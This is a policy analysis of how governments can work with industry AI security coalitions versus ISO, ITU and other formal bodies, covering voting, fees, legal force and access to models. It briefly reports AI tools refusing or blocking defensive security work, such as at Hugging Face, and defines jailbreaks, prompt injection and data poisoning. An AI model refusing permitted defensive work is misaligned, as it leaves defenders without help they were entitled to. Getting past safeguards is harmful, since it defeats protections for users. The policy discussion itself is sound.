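# Industry-led AI security coalitions and formal multilateral bodies: what governments gain and lose by working with each on standards

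## Coalitions, standards bodies and treaty organisations: how each works

A ministry that wants to influence how companies secure their AI systems usually has only a handful of specialists, and several organisations ask for their time. Companies found and mostly fund industry coalitions, which publish guidance, tools or draft standards. Formal standards bodies, of which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is the best known, write standards that governments recognise in law or trade rules. Multilateral bodies, such as the United Nations or the G7 group of industrial democracies, have states as members. A specialist who spends two years on one organisation's committee is unavailable to the others, and a ministry that writes one body's text into its regulations lends that body some of its own authority.

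Coalitions, standards bodies and treaty organisations all produce documents that look much alike. Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* uses ISO's definition of a standard as a set of rules or guidelines for repeated use, agreed by consensus among its makers and approved by a "recognized body". A coalition's guide to protecting a model may contain the same advice as a standard, line for line, but lack that approval. The organisations differ in who may join, who votes, who pays and what force the resulting documents have.

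### What AI security covers

AI security means protecting AI systems from attackers and protecting everyone else from attacks that use them. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), announced in July 2024 by its non-profit host, OASIS, works on both (OASIS, 2024). Its scope includes model theft (copying a trained model), data poisoning (planting corrupt examples in the training data), prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that the model will read) and inference attacks (querying a model to extract what it learned from private data). It also includes scaled abuse, which is using a working model to do harm in bulk.

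AI safety in the broad sense covers harm from any cause, such as a design fault, a biased hiring tool or a model that pursues a goal nobody gave it, while AI security deals with harm caused by an adversary. The two overlap in practice, since a model that follows a stranger's hidden instructions is both insecure and unsafe, and formal standards work tends to mix them. When the European Commission asked for standards to support the EU's AI Act, its request covered ten subjects, including cybersecurity, risk management, data quality and human oversight. A ministry that sends a security engineer to a committee working on such standards will probably find that much of the agenda covers subjects other than security.

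### ISO and IEC: countries vote, experts draft

ISO has 173 members, one standards body per country. Individuals and companies cannot join. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) is also made up of national committees, and the two organisations write AI standards together in a subcommittee called SC 42. A ministry takes part through its country's national body, which may be a government office or a private organisation. The American member, the American National Standards Institute, is a private non-profit, and US officials take part as one group of stakeholders among many (Kerry 2024, *Small Yards, Big Tents*).

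The ISO/IEC (2026) rules for technical work give each country one vote and one delegation in the joint committees. In each committee, a national body can be a participating member, which must vote on every formal question and contribute to meetings, or an observing member, which receives the papers and may comment and attend. Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux*, count 51 participating and 26 observing members in SC 42 as of November 2025. Any national body, whatever its status in the committee, may vote on the last two drafts of a standard.

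The duties of a participating member are a burden for a small country. A member that misses a required ballot, or that skips two meetings in a row and has no expert assigned to the work, gets a reminder. If it doesn't give a satisfactory answer within four weeks, it drops to observer status and has to wait a year before it can ask to return. Abstaining counts as taking part, so a country with nothing to say on a text can keep its seat with little effort.

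Unlike voting, drafting falls to experts who serve in a personal capacity, without binding instructions. National bodies appoint them to a working group, and many work for companies. An engineer from a large AI developer may therefore write a clause that fifty countries vote on a year later.

An ISO project starts when a simple majority of the committee's participating members approve it and at least five of them offer experts. The final text passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members voting are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions do not count. If all 51 participating members of SC 42 voted and nobody else did, 34 votes in favour would meet the two-thirds rule, but 13 votes against would defeat the text even if the other 38 members supported it. A coordinated group of mid-sized countries can therefore block a standard, though they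 cannot write one that way.

National dues cover most of the cost of the central offices in Geneva. Whoever sends an expert pays for their travel and working time, which is often the larger sum. Most standards organisations also get part of their income from selling their texts, as Kerry notes, which is why many standards are behind a paywall. Compliance with the finished standard is voluntary.

### The European bodies and the harmonised standard

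EU law recognises three standards organisations: CEN, its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, and ETSI, which began in telecommunications. CEN and CENELEC work through national members, and their joint AI committee, JTC 21, has more than a thousand experts. ETSI admits companies, universities, public agencies and civil society groups directly, and companies can vote. In 2022 the Commission objected that some multinationals had more votes in ETSI than the bodies that represent the full range of stakeholders. That December, the EU amended its standardisation regulation so that only national standards bodies can make decisions on standards the Commission requests.

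The Commission and the four EFTA countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland) provide part of the funding for all three organisations. Their payment to ETSI fell from just over €3 million in 2021 to just under €1.5 million in 2023, and Hennessy and Mügge found no public explanation for the cut. They count such funding among the ways the Commission can steer these legally private associations.

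Harmonised standards, which companies can follow to show that they comply with European law, set the European system apart. The Commission sends the standards organisations a request that spells out what the law demands. They accept it and draft the standard, and consultants compare the draft with the law. If the draft passes, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and from that day the authorities must presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to make its own case. About a fifth of CEN and CENELEC's 19,000 standards support European law in this way. The share is far higher in AI. Hennessy and Mügge found that 31 of JTC 21's 40 projects were marked to become harmonised standards. ETSI had 56 AI standards published or in progress, many of them on cybersecurity, but none had that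 status.

Governments outside the EU can influence European AI standards through ISO and IEC. Under long-standing agreements, CEN and CENELEC can adopt an ISO or IEC text as a European standard, with or without changes. Roughly 20 of SC 42's 82 published or planned standards overlap with the European programme, so a Japanese or Canadian expert who shapes one of them has some influence on how companies will comply with the AI Act.

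### ITU and other bodies of states

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, is both a formal standards body and a multilateral body. Its members are 194 states, and more than a thousand companies, universities and other organisations take part alongside them, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Companies can join as "sector members", with access to all the study groups that draft standards, or as "associates" of a single group; ITU's *Membership categories* also lists a class for universities. Companies submit proposals and argue for them, and most technical texts pass by consensus. If there is a formal vote, only states can vote.

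Both states and other members pay to belong to ITU. Its price list sets the annual fee for the standardisation arm at 31,800 Swiss francs for a sector member, 10,600 for an associate and 3,975 for a university, with lower rates for some applicants. States choose how many units of contribution to pay, or what fraction of one. ITU has provisionally set the unit for 2028 to 2031 at 318,000 francs, ten times the ordinary sector member fee. Civil society groups have no membership category of their own, and ECNL (2025), a European non-profit that works on the law affecting such groups, calls the fees very high for them, if not prohibitive.

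ITU standards are called Recommendations, and they are voluntary unless a state makes them compulsory, unlike ITU's treaties, such as the one on radio frequencies, which bind the states that join them.

The G7 and the UN General Assembly have no comparable process for technical drafting. Officials negotiate the text, governments pay for the meetings, and companies are heard only when a government chooses to consult them. The result can range from a statement of intent to a treaty. The G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers is closer to a statement of intent, since governments agreed on it among themselves and it is voluntary for companies. Even a treaty generally binds companies only after each state has passed a law to implement it.

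### A coalition with a price list

CoSAI is a fairly typical industry coalition. Its founding premier sponsors were Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal. Anyone can contribute to the technical work for free after signing a licence agreement, and CoSAI's *Mission and Scope* sets no conditions on who employs them. Organisations must pay if they want a share in decisions. CoSAI's *Join Us* lists a premier rate of $70,000 a year, while ordinary sponsors pay between $2,600 and $31,500 depending on how many people they employ. Universities, non-profit trade associations, local government agencies and national agencies from developing economies pay $1,300. There is no separate rate for national agencies from rich countries, which would presumably pay by headcount like companies.

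According to the list of benefits, paying members can sit on the governing board, where each organisation has one vote. They approve specifications, appoint people to the technical steering committee and decide when to submit finished work to ISO, IEC or ITU. An official who joins only as an unpaid contributor can improve a document but has no vote on whether it is published.

Other coalitions also sell membership in tiers. The Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation set up for software that lets AI models act on a user's behalf, signed up 97 new Gold and Silver members less than three months after it began (Nalley, 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*). The Frontier Model Forum has a narrower membership of companies that build the most capable models. The newest coalition, the Open Secure AI Alliance, shares open tools for finding and fixing security flaws. NVIDIA launched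 it in July 2026 and handed it to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*.

A coalition's publications have no legal force of their own and, strictly speaking, neither do ISO standards. The practical difference between them depends on how governments, buyers and courts use them.

### How a voluntary text gains force

The most direct way to give a standard legal effect is to refer to it in a law. American agencies do this by incorporating standards into regulations by reference, which makes the standards compulsory. Kerry gives the example of the US Energy Department, which in 2023 adopted an ISO method for testing industrial pumps. A 1995 statute and a White House circular direct agencies to use voluntary consensus standards, meaning standards agreed under open and balanced procedures with a right of appeal, unless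 that would be unlawful or impractical. Companies may ignore a European harmonised standard, but few will want to, because they would then have to persuade a regulator from first principles that they comply with the law.

Purchasers can also make a standard compulsory in practice, without legislation. Where a few large buyers dominate a market, they can insist that suppliers hold a certificate showing they meet it. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this works as well for AI, because developers sell general-purpose models into so many sectors that no single buyer has much leverage. Their 50 interviews with standards experts support this view. Take-up of international AI standards was low, with a few exceptions such as the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. Interviewees attributed this partly to competition from coalitions and government institutes, which publish documents that serve much the same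 purpose. Governments are large buyers too, though, and a ministry with no power to regulate can still write a security standard into its contracts.

After something goes wrong, a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care will often look at what its industry recommends. A coalition's guidance can serve as evidence, just as an ISO standard can, but it rarely settles the case, and the court may require more care than the industry does. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though most of the trade did without them too.

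Trade rules are the last route, and they distinguish formal bodies from coalitions more than any other. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, member states must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist. If a state does so for an accepted purpose such as safety, its regulation is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. This duty has two large gaps. First, a state may depart from an international standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. The Agreement names national security as one such aim, so states can depart from standards more easily for security rules than for most others. Second, as Kerry points out, the Agreement covers products but not services. Much AI reaches users as an online service, and it is uncertain how far the duty applies there, although many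 countries voluntarily follow the same approach for services.

### The WTO's six principles

Everything in that duty turns on which standards count as international. People often describe ISO, IEC and ITU as the bodies that the WTO recognises, but the Agreement contains no list. In November 2000 the committee of member states that oversees it adopted six principles for making international standards instead. The full text is in the WTO's *TBT Committee decisions and recommendations since 1 January 1995* (2017). In brief:

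- Transparency: the body announces planned standards early, leaves time for written comments and publishes the result promptly.
- Openness: relevant bodies from at least all WTO members may join without discrimination and take part at every stage, voting included.
- Impartiality and consensus: the process favours no particular supplier, country or region, and tries to reconcile conflicting arguments.
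- Effectiveness and relevance: standards answer regulatory and market needs, do not distort competition, and where possible specify performance and leave the design open.
- Coherence: bodies avoid duplicating or contradicting each other's work.
- Development dimension: bodies look for tangible ways to help developing countries take part.

On one reading, any organisation can produce international standards if its process meets the six principles. Weiss (2016), writing for ASTM International, an American standards body outside the ISO system, argued that the process, not the name of the body, makes a standard international. ASTM has an obvious interest in that view, but the US government also holds it. The Commerce Department's Trade Compliance Center stresses in *What are International Standards?* that the Agreement identifies no particular bodies, and the United States has got trade partners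 to agree to judge standards by the six principles.

Even so, the principles fit some organisations much better than others. "Relevant bodies of at least all WTO members" nearly describes ISO, which has one standards body per country. CoSAI does well on access to the work, because outsiders can join in the drafting for free. It does worse on voting, which requires a fee, and on impartiality, because the sponsors who approve its specifications include large suppliers of the technology. A fee that anyone may pay is arguably non-discriminatory, but a discount for agencies from poorer countries only begins to address the development dimension. The committee also made clear that the principles apply equally when an international body delegates technical work to another organisation, so a body cannot avoid them by delegating.

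The table lists the founding date and type of the bodies that matter most for AI security standards. All the industry coalitions in it were founded in 2023 or later.

| Body | Founded | Type |
|---|---|---|
| ITU | 1865 | Formal standards body and multilateral body |
| IEC | 1906 | Formal standards body |
| United Nations | 1945 | Multilateral body |
| ISO | 1947 | Formal standards body |
| CEN | 1961 | Formal standards body (European) |
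| CENELEC | 1973 | Formal standards body (European) |
| G7 | 1975 | Multilateral body |
| ETSI | 1988 | Formal standards body (European) |
| OASIS Open | 1993 | Host foundation |
| WTO | 1995 | Multilateral body |
| Linux Foundation | 2000 | Host foundation |
| SC 42 | 2018 | Joint ISO/IEC committee |
| JTC 21 | 2021 | Joint CEN-CENELEC committee |
| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | Industry coalition |
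| CAISI (US Center for AI Standards and Innovation) | 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute | Government agency |
| CoSAI | 2024 | Industry coalition |
| Agentic AI Foundation | 2025 | Industry coalition |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | 2026 | Industry coalition |

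## Who controls an industry coalition

When an AI security initiative invites a government to take part, officials need to know whether participants make decisions jointly and, if so, who else would have a say. Only an organisation with voting members can offer a government a seat, but press coverage can make such an organisation look much like an open letter or one company's programme.

### Letters, company programmes and membership bodies

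On 27 August 2026 more than 100 companies and organisations published an open letter on cyber defence. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, as well as payment companies such as Visa and security firms such as CrowdStrike (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*). They argue that defenders have a short "defenders' window" in which AI can help them fix old flaws before AI-enabled attacks spread. They ask governments to coordinate defence across borders, fund protection for essential services that lack staff or money, and impose consequences on attackers. They also ask the developers of the most advanced models to provide access, funding and training. The organisers expect more signatures, but the letter has no board, budget or rules, so governments can reply to it or act on it but have no organisation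 to join.

A single company's programme can look like a coalition. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA among the partners, and gives the aim as free access for open-source maintainers to advanced AI that finds and patches flaws. Anthropic supplies the model, Claude Mythos Preview, and up to $100 million in usage credits. Partners may have some influence, but Anthropic owns the model and can decide who uses it. A ministry that wants access has to negotiate with Anthropic, much as it would with any other supplier.

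A membership body has terms of admission and continues to make decisions after it launches. CoSAI and the Frontier Model Forum are clearly membership bodies. The Open Secure AI Alliance also has members, but its public documents include much less about how they make decisions.

### Seven things to check

An official can learn most of what matters about a membership body from a few documents:

1. The charter. Look for the scope, the subjects outside it and who can amend it.
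2. The board. Find out who appoints each member and where the chairs work.
3. The fees and what each level buys. A board vote is worth far more to a government than a logo on a website.
4. The voting rules. Check who votes at each stage, what majority a text needs and what happens to members who miss meetings.
5. The intellectual-property terms. Check who may reuse the documents and which patents the members promise not to enforce.
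6. The host foundation. See which decisions need its approval and who sits on its own board.
7. Lobbying. Read what the coalition asks of policymakers, then search for it in the lobbying registers in Washington and Brussels.

The ministry should ask in writing for any missing information before it accepts an invitation. Most tax-exempt non-profits in the United States must also let the public see their annual tax return, Form 990, which lists income, directors and the best-paid staff.

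### CoSAI: one sponsor, one vote, with an inner committee

CoSAI's published charter (2024) excludes misinformation, hateful content and bias, along with the use of models to generate malware or phishing messages. It would therefore not cover the main concern of a ministry worried about criminals who write malware with a chatbot. The ministry could not get the scope extended later, because under OASIS's *Open Project Rules* (2022), which apply to CoSAI, a project's board may clarify or narrow its binding scope but not widen it.

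CoSAI's sponsors have equal votes on its governing board, whatever they pay. The technical steering committee also sends one voting representative, who must be one of its non-sponsor members so that no organisation gets two votes. CoSAI lists David LaBianca of Google and Omar Santos of Cisco as the board's co-chairs, and people from IBM and Anthropic as co-chairs of the steering committee.

Money matters more on the steering committee. Under the rules that CoSAI's board approved in August 2024 and updated in October 2025, each premier or founding sponsor may name a representative, but other sponsors may not. The board appoints the non-sponsors by consensus, with at least two in total and at most one for each active workstream (a working group on one subject). The rules currently set the number at three.

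CoSAI named 14 founding sponsors, and in September 2024 OASIS announced four more premier sponsors: EY, Protect AI, Trend Micro and Zscaler. If all 18 took up their seats, they would outnumber the non-sponsors six to one. The rules also limit each legal entity to one voting seat, so a parent company and its subsidiary could each hold one. Google and the security company Wiz were both founding sponsors, and in March 2025 Google agreed to buy Wiz.

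The steering committee must approve a finished paper before the board decides on it. The workstream's leaders first secure agreement among the contributors. The committee and the board then have five days to review the text, and a majority of the whole committee must vote for it. After that, the board holds a call for consensus lasting three to five days. A formal specification requires at least 14 days' notice and a supermajority of the board.

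Day-to-day work proceeds by "lazy consensus", in which silence counts as agreement. Anyone proposing a major change should allow at least seven working days for comments, so an official who needs three weeks to clear a position with other departments will often have agreed by default. A committee member who misses two meetings in a row, without sending an alternate or giving notice, loses their vote and must attend two in a row to regain it.

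Anyone may copy and adapt CoSAI's documents if they give credit, so a ministry can put a passage into its own guidance without asking. Contributors to a specification promise not to enforce their patents that are needed to implement what they contributed. Organisations on the board extend that promise to the whole of any specification the board approves, including the parts they did not write.

These terms apply to public bodies too. If an official contributes on behalf of an agency, the agency must sign the contributor agreement as well, or OASIS has to refuse the contribution. A ministry's lawyers should therefore read the agreement before its engineers start work.

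A government agency can get a vote in CoSAI by paying for sponsorship, which brings a board seat, or by persuading the board to give it a non-sponsor seat on the steering committee. CoSAI describes the non-sponsor seats as being for academic, non-profit and government entities, but its rules do not reserve one for a government. In March 2025, eight months after CoSAI's launch, the board voted to invite its first non-sponsor, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. The vote was unanimous, according to *CosAI welcomes OWASP!* (van der Veer, 2025).

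None of CoSAI's 18 sponsors named by September 2024 is a government agency. *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (CoSAI, 2025) nonetheless describes the coalition as bringing together experts from industry, government and academia. Government officials may be among them as unpaid contributors, who have no vote.

### The Frontier Model Forum: a club of developers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In their launch announcement, the founders limited membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models), show a strong commitment to their safety, and are willing to support the Forum's work. These conditions exclude banks that rely on such models and the regulators that supervise those banks.

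The Frontier Model Forum describes itself as an "industry-supported" non-profit that draws on the expertise of its member companies. It also has its own staff. Its first executive director, Chris Meserole, came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in October 2023. The Forum's three mandates are to identify best practices and support standards development, to advance research, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. Its home page does not list fees, board members or voting rules, so a ministry would have to ask for them.

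Officials should read the Forum's reports as the joint view of a few competitors that build the same kind of product. That view can still be valuable, because some of the reports draw on experience that is rare outside these companies. One covers tests of whether a model could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons or carry out advanced cyber attacks, and few outsiders have run such tests on unreleased models. The founders' conditions for membership exclude government agencies, so an agency that works with the Forum is an outside partner, with whatever rights it can negotiate.

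### The Open Secure AI Alliance: members first, rules later

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, shortly after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi-K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best closed models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it on their own machines. The alliance's launch was partly an argument about whether governments should welcome such models.

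In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, NVIDIA argues that defenders need both open and closed AI models. It bases its case on a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During Hugging Face's investigation, closed AI tools blocked some of the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company instead ran an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on its own infrastructure to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion. NVIDIA accepts that people can misuse open models or remove their safeguards, but argues that closed models carry risks too.

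In the announcement, NVIDIA asked policymakers to treat open models and security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities", and warned that blanket restrictions on open frontier systems would weaken defence and concentrate power in a few providers. It also called on governments and companies to invest in shared datasets, attack simulators and testing tools. The Hugging Face case is a fair example of what defenders lose when a supplier's safeguards hinder them, but a single incident cannot show whether open models help defenders more than attackers. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells the chips that companies need to run their own models.

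OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stayed out of the Alliance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company had declined because he was worried about people turning open-weight models into weapons, The Stack reported. He called for mandatory safety tests for all AI models. All three companies did sign a joint appeal, the August letter on cyber defence. Given Amodei's objection, a government that joins the Alliance could appear to be taking a side in a dispute it may later have to settle by law.

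The Alliance had more than 40 organisations at its launch, according to Linuxiac's *NVIDIA and Linux Foundation Form Open Secure AI Alliance*. Eight days later, on 4 August, it had more than 120, according to the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Goodtech's *NVIDIA confie son alliance de sécurité IA à la Linux Foundation* (2026) still gave the figure as "more than 120" on 7 September, and NVIDIA's own page named 122 organisations, including NVIDIA, on 25 October. Membership roughly tripled in the first eight days, so the Alliance probably asks little of those who join.

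The label "inaugural partner" does not show that a member was there at the start. On launch day, the list in the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* did not include Amazon. By 25 October, NVIDIA's page listed Amazon as an "inaugural partner", along with Canonical, the maker of Ubuntu, which Goodtech had reported as a new member in September. Some partners own others on the list, as Microsoft owns GitHub and IBM owns Red Hat. The list includes Wiz but not Google. None of the 122 partners is a government agency.

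NVIDIA's announcement contained no charter, board, fee schedule or voting rules. On 2 September the Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, and the Linux Foundation (2026) issued a press release on 14 September. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026), the Foundation had been a partner from the first day, and its stated role was to provide neutral ground for competitors. The article refers to "neutral governance" but names no board members and describes no votes.

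The visible changes were administrative. The new website, Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*, enrols applicants through the Linux Foundation's system and carries the Foundation's copyright notice. The Alliance invites "government partners" to join and says participants can help shape guidance for policymakers and regulators. It also asks for public comments on SAFE, a proposed scheme for sharing reports of AI incidents. On the day of the move, the site listed no charter, board or fees.

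The move therefore ended NVIDIA's formal role as host, but public records do not show who now decides what the Alliance publishes. A charter may well exist, since the Linux Foundation has one for comparable projects. A ministry should obtain it before joining, because an invitation without voting rules does not show whether a government partner would have a vote, a right to comment or only its name on the list of partners.

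### What a neutral host does

A host foundation such as OASIS gives a coalition a legal home, staff and a rulebook, so that no member has to own the project. Competitors are more likely to contribute code if none of them can later take control of it. OASIS checks that specifications conform to its rules and keeps a public archive that project members cannot delete. Under its handbook, the people who propose a project set the technical agenda.

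Coalition rules differ considerably by host. The closest guide to what the Alliance might adopt is OpenSSF, an older Linux Foundation project on the security of open-source software. *The Open Source Security Foundation Charter* (2023) lets premier members appoint their own board representatives, while general members elect shared ones. Board meetings are private by default. At CoSAI, by contrast, even the smallest sponsor has its own board vote, and OASIS requires a public note of every meeting's outcome. If the Alliance copied OpenSSF's rules, a ministry in a lower tier might share a representative with dozens of companies.

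A coalition's host can also have a veto over changes to its rules. New OpenSSF members sign a *Participation Agreement* with the charter attached, and the board can change that charter only with the approval of OpenSSF's host, the Linux Foundation. This protects members from sudden rule changes by those who pay the most. It also means that a government has to consider who controls the host.

CoSAI's paying members can vote and stand in elections to the board of OASIS, which hosts CoSAI. Santos, the co-chair from Cisco, already sits on that board, according to CoSAI's *Leadership Team*. This is normal for a membership organisation and is not evidence of misconduct. But a host with such a board is unlikely to make CoSAI admit more consumers or regulators against its sponsors' wishes.

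### The Circular A-119 test

US policy offers a ready-made check for bodies like these. It comes from Circular A-119, the White House instruction that steers American agencies towards voluntary consensus standards. OMB (2016), the White House budget office, kept that preference when it revised the circular. A body produces such standards if its process has five attributes:

- Openness: interested parties can take part on fair terms, under transparent procedures.
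- Balance: a broad range of parties is involved, and no single interest dominates decisions.
- Due process: participants get notice of meetings, time to review drafts, access to each other's objections and an impartial way to resolve conflicts.
- Appeals: someone impartial hears complaints about procedure.
- Consensus: the text has general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after fair consideration of objections.

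The table applies the test to the three coalitions. The entries for the Forum are based on the founders' membership conditions and the Forum's home page, and those for the Alliance on its website as of 2 September and NVIDIA's partner list of 25 October.

| Attribute | CoSAI | Frontier Model Forum | Open Secure AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Largely met: anyone may contribute free, but most votes require a fee | Not met: only frontier developers may join | Partly met: open invitation and public comments, no voting terms |
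| Balance | Doubtful: suppliers dominate the founding sponsors | Not met: every member is a developer | Unknown: some users among the partners, no named board |
| Due process | Largely met: public rules, notice periods and archives | No public procedure on the home page | No public procedure on the website |
| Appeals | Met for procedure, through OASIS | No public procedure on the home page | No public procedure on the website |
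| Consensus | Largely met: consensus by default, a supermajority for specifications | No public rule on the home page | No public rule on the website |

Balance is the hardest of the five to judge because the circular sets no numerical limit. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) says that no interest group should normally hold more than a third of the seats on a body that decides safety-related standards, or a majority on one that decides other standards. Nine of CoSAI's 14 founding sponsors (64 per cent) sell AI models, chips or the cloud services that run them: Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere and OpenAI. That share would exceed either limit if the nine counted as one interest, though they may not, since they compete with each other. Later sponsors such as EY have also changed the mix, so a ministry should repeat the count with the current board.

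Some people who work with consortia think the test demands too much of these groups. Updegrove (2014), in *Response of Andrew Updegrove to Request for Comments*, defended the consortium model in objecting to a draft of the revised circular. He is a lawyer who had represented more than 100 standards organisations, most of them consortia. He wrote that nearly all consortia charge for taking part in drafting, and that free participation would destroy the main reason to pay. He believed that few had an appeals process and warned that adding one could delay a standard by weeks or months. He also doubted that non-technical people would want to join technical working groups or would contribute much to them.

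Updegrove was defending the way his clients work, but fees are a real difficulty. CoSAI avoids much of it by letting people draft for free and charging them to vote. It also took its rules on appeals and notice from OASIS, so a new coalition need not write its own. Balance is harder to copy because it depends on who joins and who can afford to stay.

An American agency can still use a document that fails the test, because OMB allows private-sector standards that meet the agency's needs, whether or not a voluntary consensus body wrote them. OMB treats how closely a standard fits the definition as one factor among several. An agency could therefore adopt a good technical paper from the Forum if it had a sound reason and did not call the paper a consensus standard.

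The same five attributes also matter in antitrust law. A 2004 US statute protects qualifying standards developers from the strictest antitrust rule, under which courts condemn certain agreements between competitors without weighing their effects. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, an industry group, sought that protection when NSS Labs, a company that tests security products, sued it. In June 2019 the US Justice Department argued that the court should not dismiss the claim yet, because whether the group qualified was a question of fact. Before an official joins a coalition's board, the agency's lawyers should ask whether the coalition would qualify.

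## What access governments get to models, threat information and research

Access is probably what a government most wants from AI companies, and a standards committee is a poor way to get it. An agency may want to use an advanced model, for example to search its own software for flaws. It may also want early warning of threats and vulnerabilities, unpublished company research, or time with the engineers who build the systems. These four kinds of access come through different channels, and getting one does not entitle an agency to the others.

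In talks with OpenAI in May 2026, South Korea's science ministry won a place in the company's access programme for governments, so a Korean agency can use its latest models. The ministry also asked OpenAI to work with Korea's AI Safety Institute on safety evaluations and joint research. OpenAI agreed only to "actively review" that request, DigitalToday reported.

### Using the models: OpenAI's programme for governments

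Ordinary AI models often refuse security work, because defenders and attackers look for flaws in much the same way. In February 2026 OpenAI began a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets vetted customers use its most capable models for this work. In April it demonstrated a security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to about 50 federal cyber defenders in Washington, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). It also briefed US state governments and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand). Government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers. By the end of the month OpenAI had published a plan to open the programme to American agencies at every level of government, including public health systems and emergency services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI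 To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*.

According to DigitalToday, an OpenAI official demonstrated the models at a workshop with the Korean ministry on 18 May, when the ministry was still discussing whether its internet security agency, KISA, or its AI Safety Institute should take part. Nine days later the ministry announced that it had joined the government version, Government Trusted Access for Cyber (GTAC), and that KISA would handle the work. South Korea and Japan were the first Asian countries to join.

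GTAC's rules are those of a supplier dealing with customers, although the Korean press called it a consultative body. Its legal terms let OpenAI suspend or end a customer's access without a refund, or add new conditions, "in its sole discretion". Government users may do only defensive work that supports an approved government mission or protected infrastructure. They may not share access with third parties without OpenAI's written consent, and contractors may use it only within the approved scope. Before using the model to help a regional hospital, KISA would have to check that the hospital fell within that scope.

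Under OpenAI's terms, customers promise to cover the company's costs if a third party sues over a use of their access that breaks those terms, and the usual limits on a customer's liability do not apply. Governments are exempt only if their own law forbids such a promise.

American public bodies get better commercial terms. OpenAI offers them half-price usage, extra support for their cyber defenders and free licences, which normally cost $15 per user per month. The offer extends to state, local and tribal governments and covers a public workforce of about 23 million people.

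A foreign agency's access also depends on the supplier's home government. *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can’t Afford To Botch* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, mentions US export controls on Anthropic's latest models. Such controls can stop a company from serving a foreign ministry even if it wants to keep the ministry as a customer. Anthropic's Project Glasswing also gives selected partners access to an advanced model, and participants outside the United States could likewise lose access through a decision by either Anthropic or the US government.

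### Testing the models: CAISI's agreements

An agency that tests a model learns what the model can do, but does not necessarily gain the ability to use it. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the testing. It signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

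The new agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release and research their capabilities and security. Developers may hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. This matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out, and a tester who sees only the refusal can't tell what an attacker would get after defeating the safeguard.

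CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time it announced the agreements. In *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, Gold quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who said CAISI lacks the staff and computing power of the big technology companies. She thought the partnerships could bring in more resources. But an agency that relies on a developer's staff and computers to test that developer's model is less independent than one with its own.

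The agreements can change when the government changes. MeriTalk reported that CAISI renegotiated the two agreements from 2024 to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Companies and the agency therefore both have to allow for the other side changing its position.

Governments can get access to test models from developers based in other countries. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and in April 2026 it published an evaluation of GPT-5.5's cyber abilities. One version of the model solved a complex cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, according to *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), the Frontier Model Forum director's statement to a US House subcommittee. In return for access, the institute offers skilled testers whose findings help the developer. A ministry without such testers would find it harder to get the same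 access and would have little use for it.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members tell each other

In March 2025 all the Forum's member companies signed an agreement to share information on risks specific to the most advanced models. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories:

- Vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and data poisoning.
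- Threats, meaning attempts to steal or tamper with models, including who might be behind them and how they work.
- Capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help make biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks or act on its own in dangerous ways.

Only member companies could receive the information. At the end of that year, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found details of the agreement's implementation and use "unclear".

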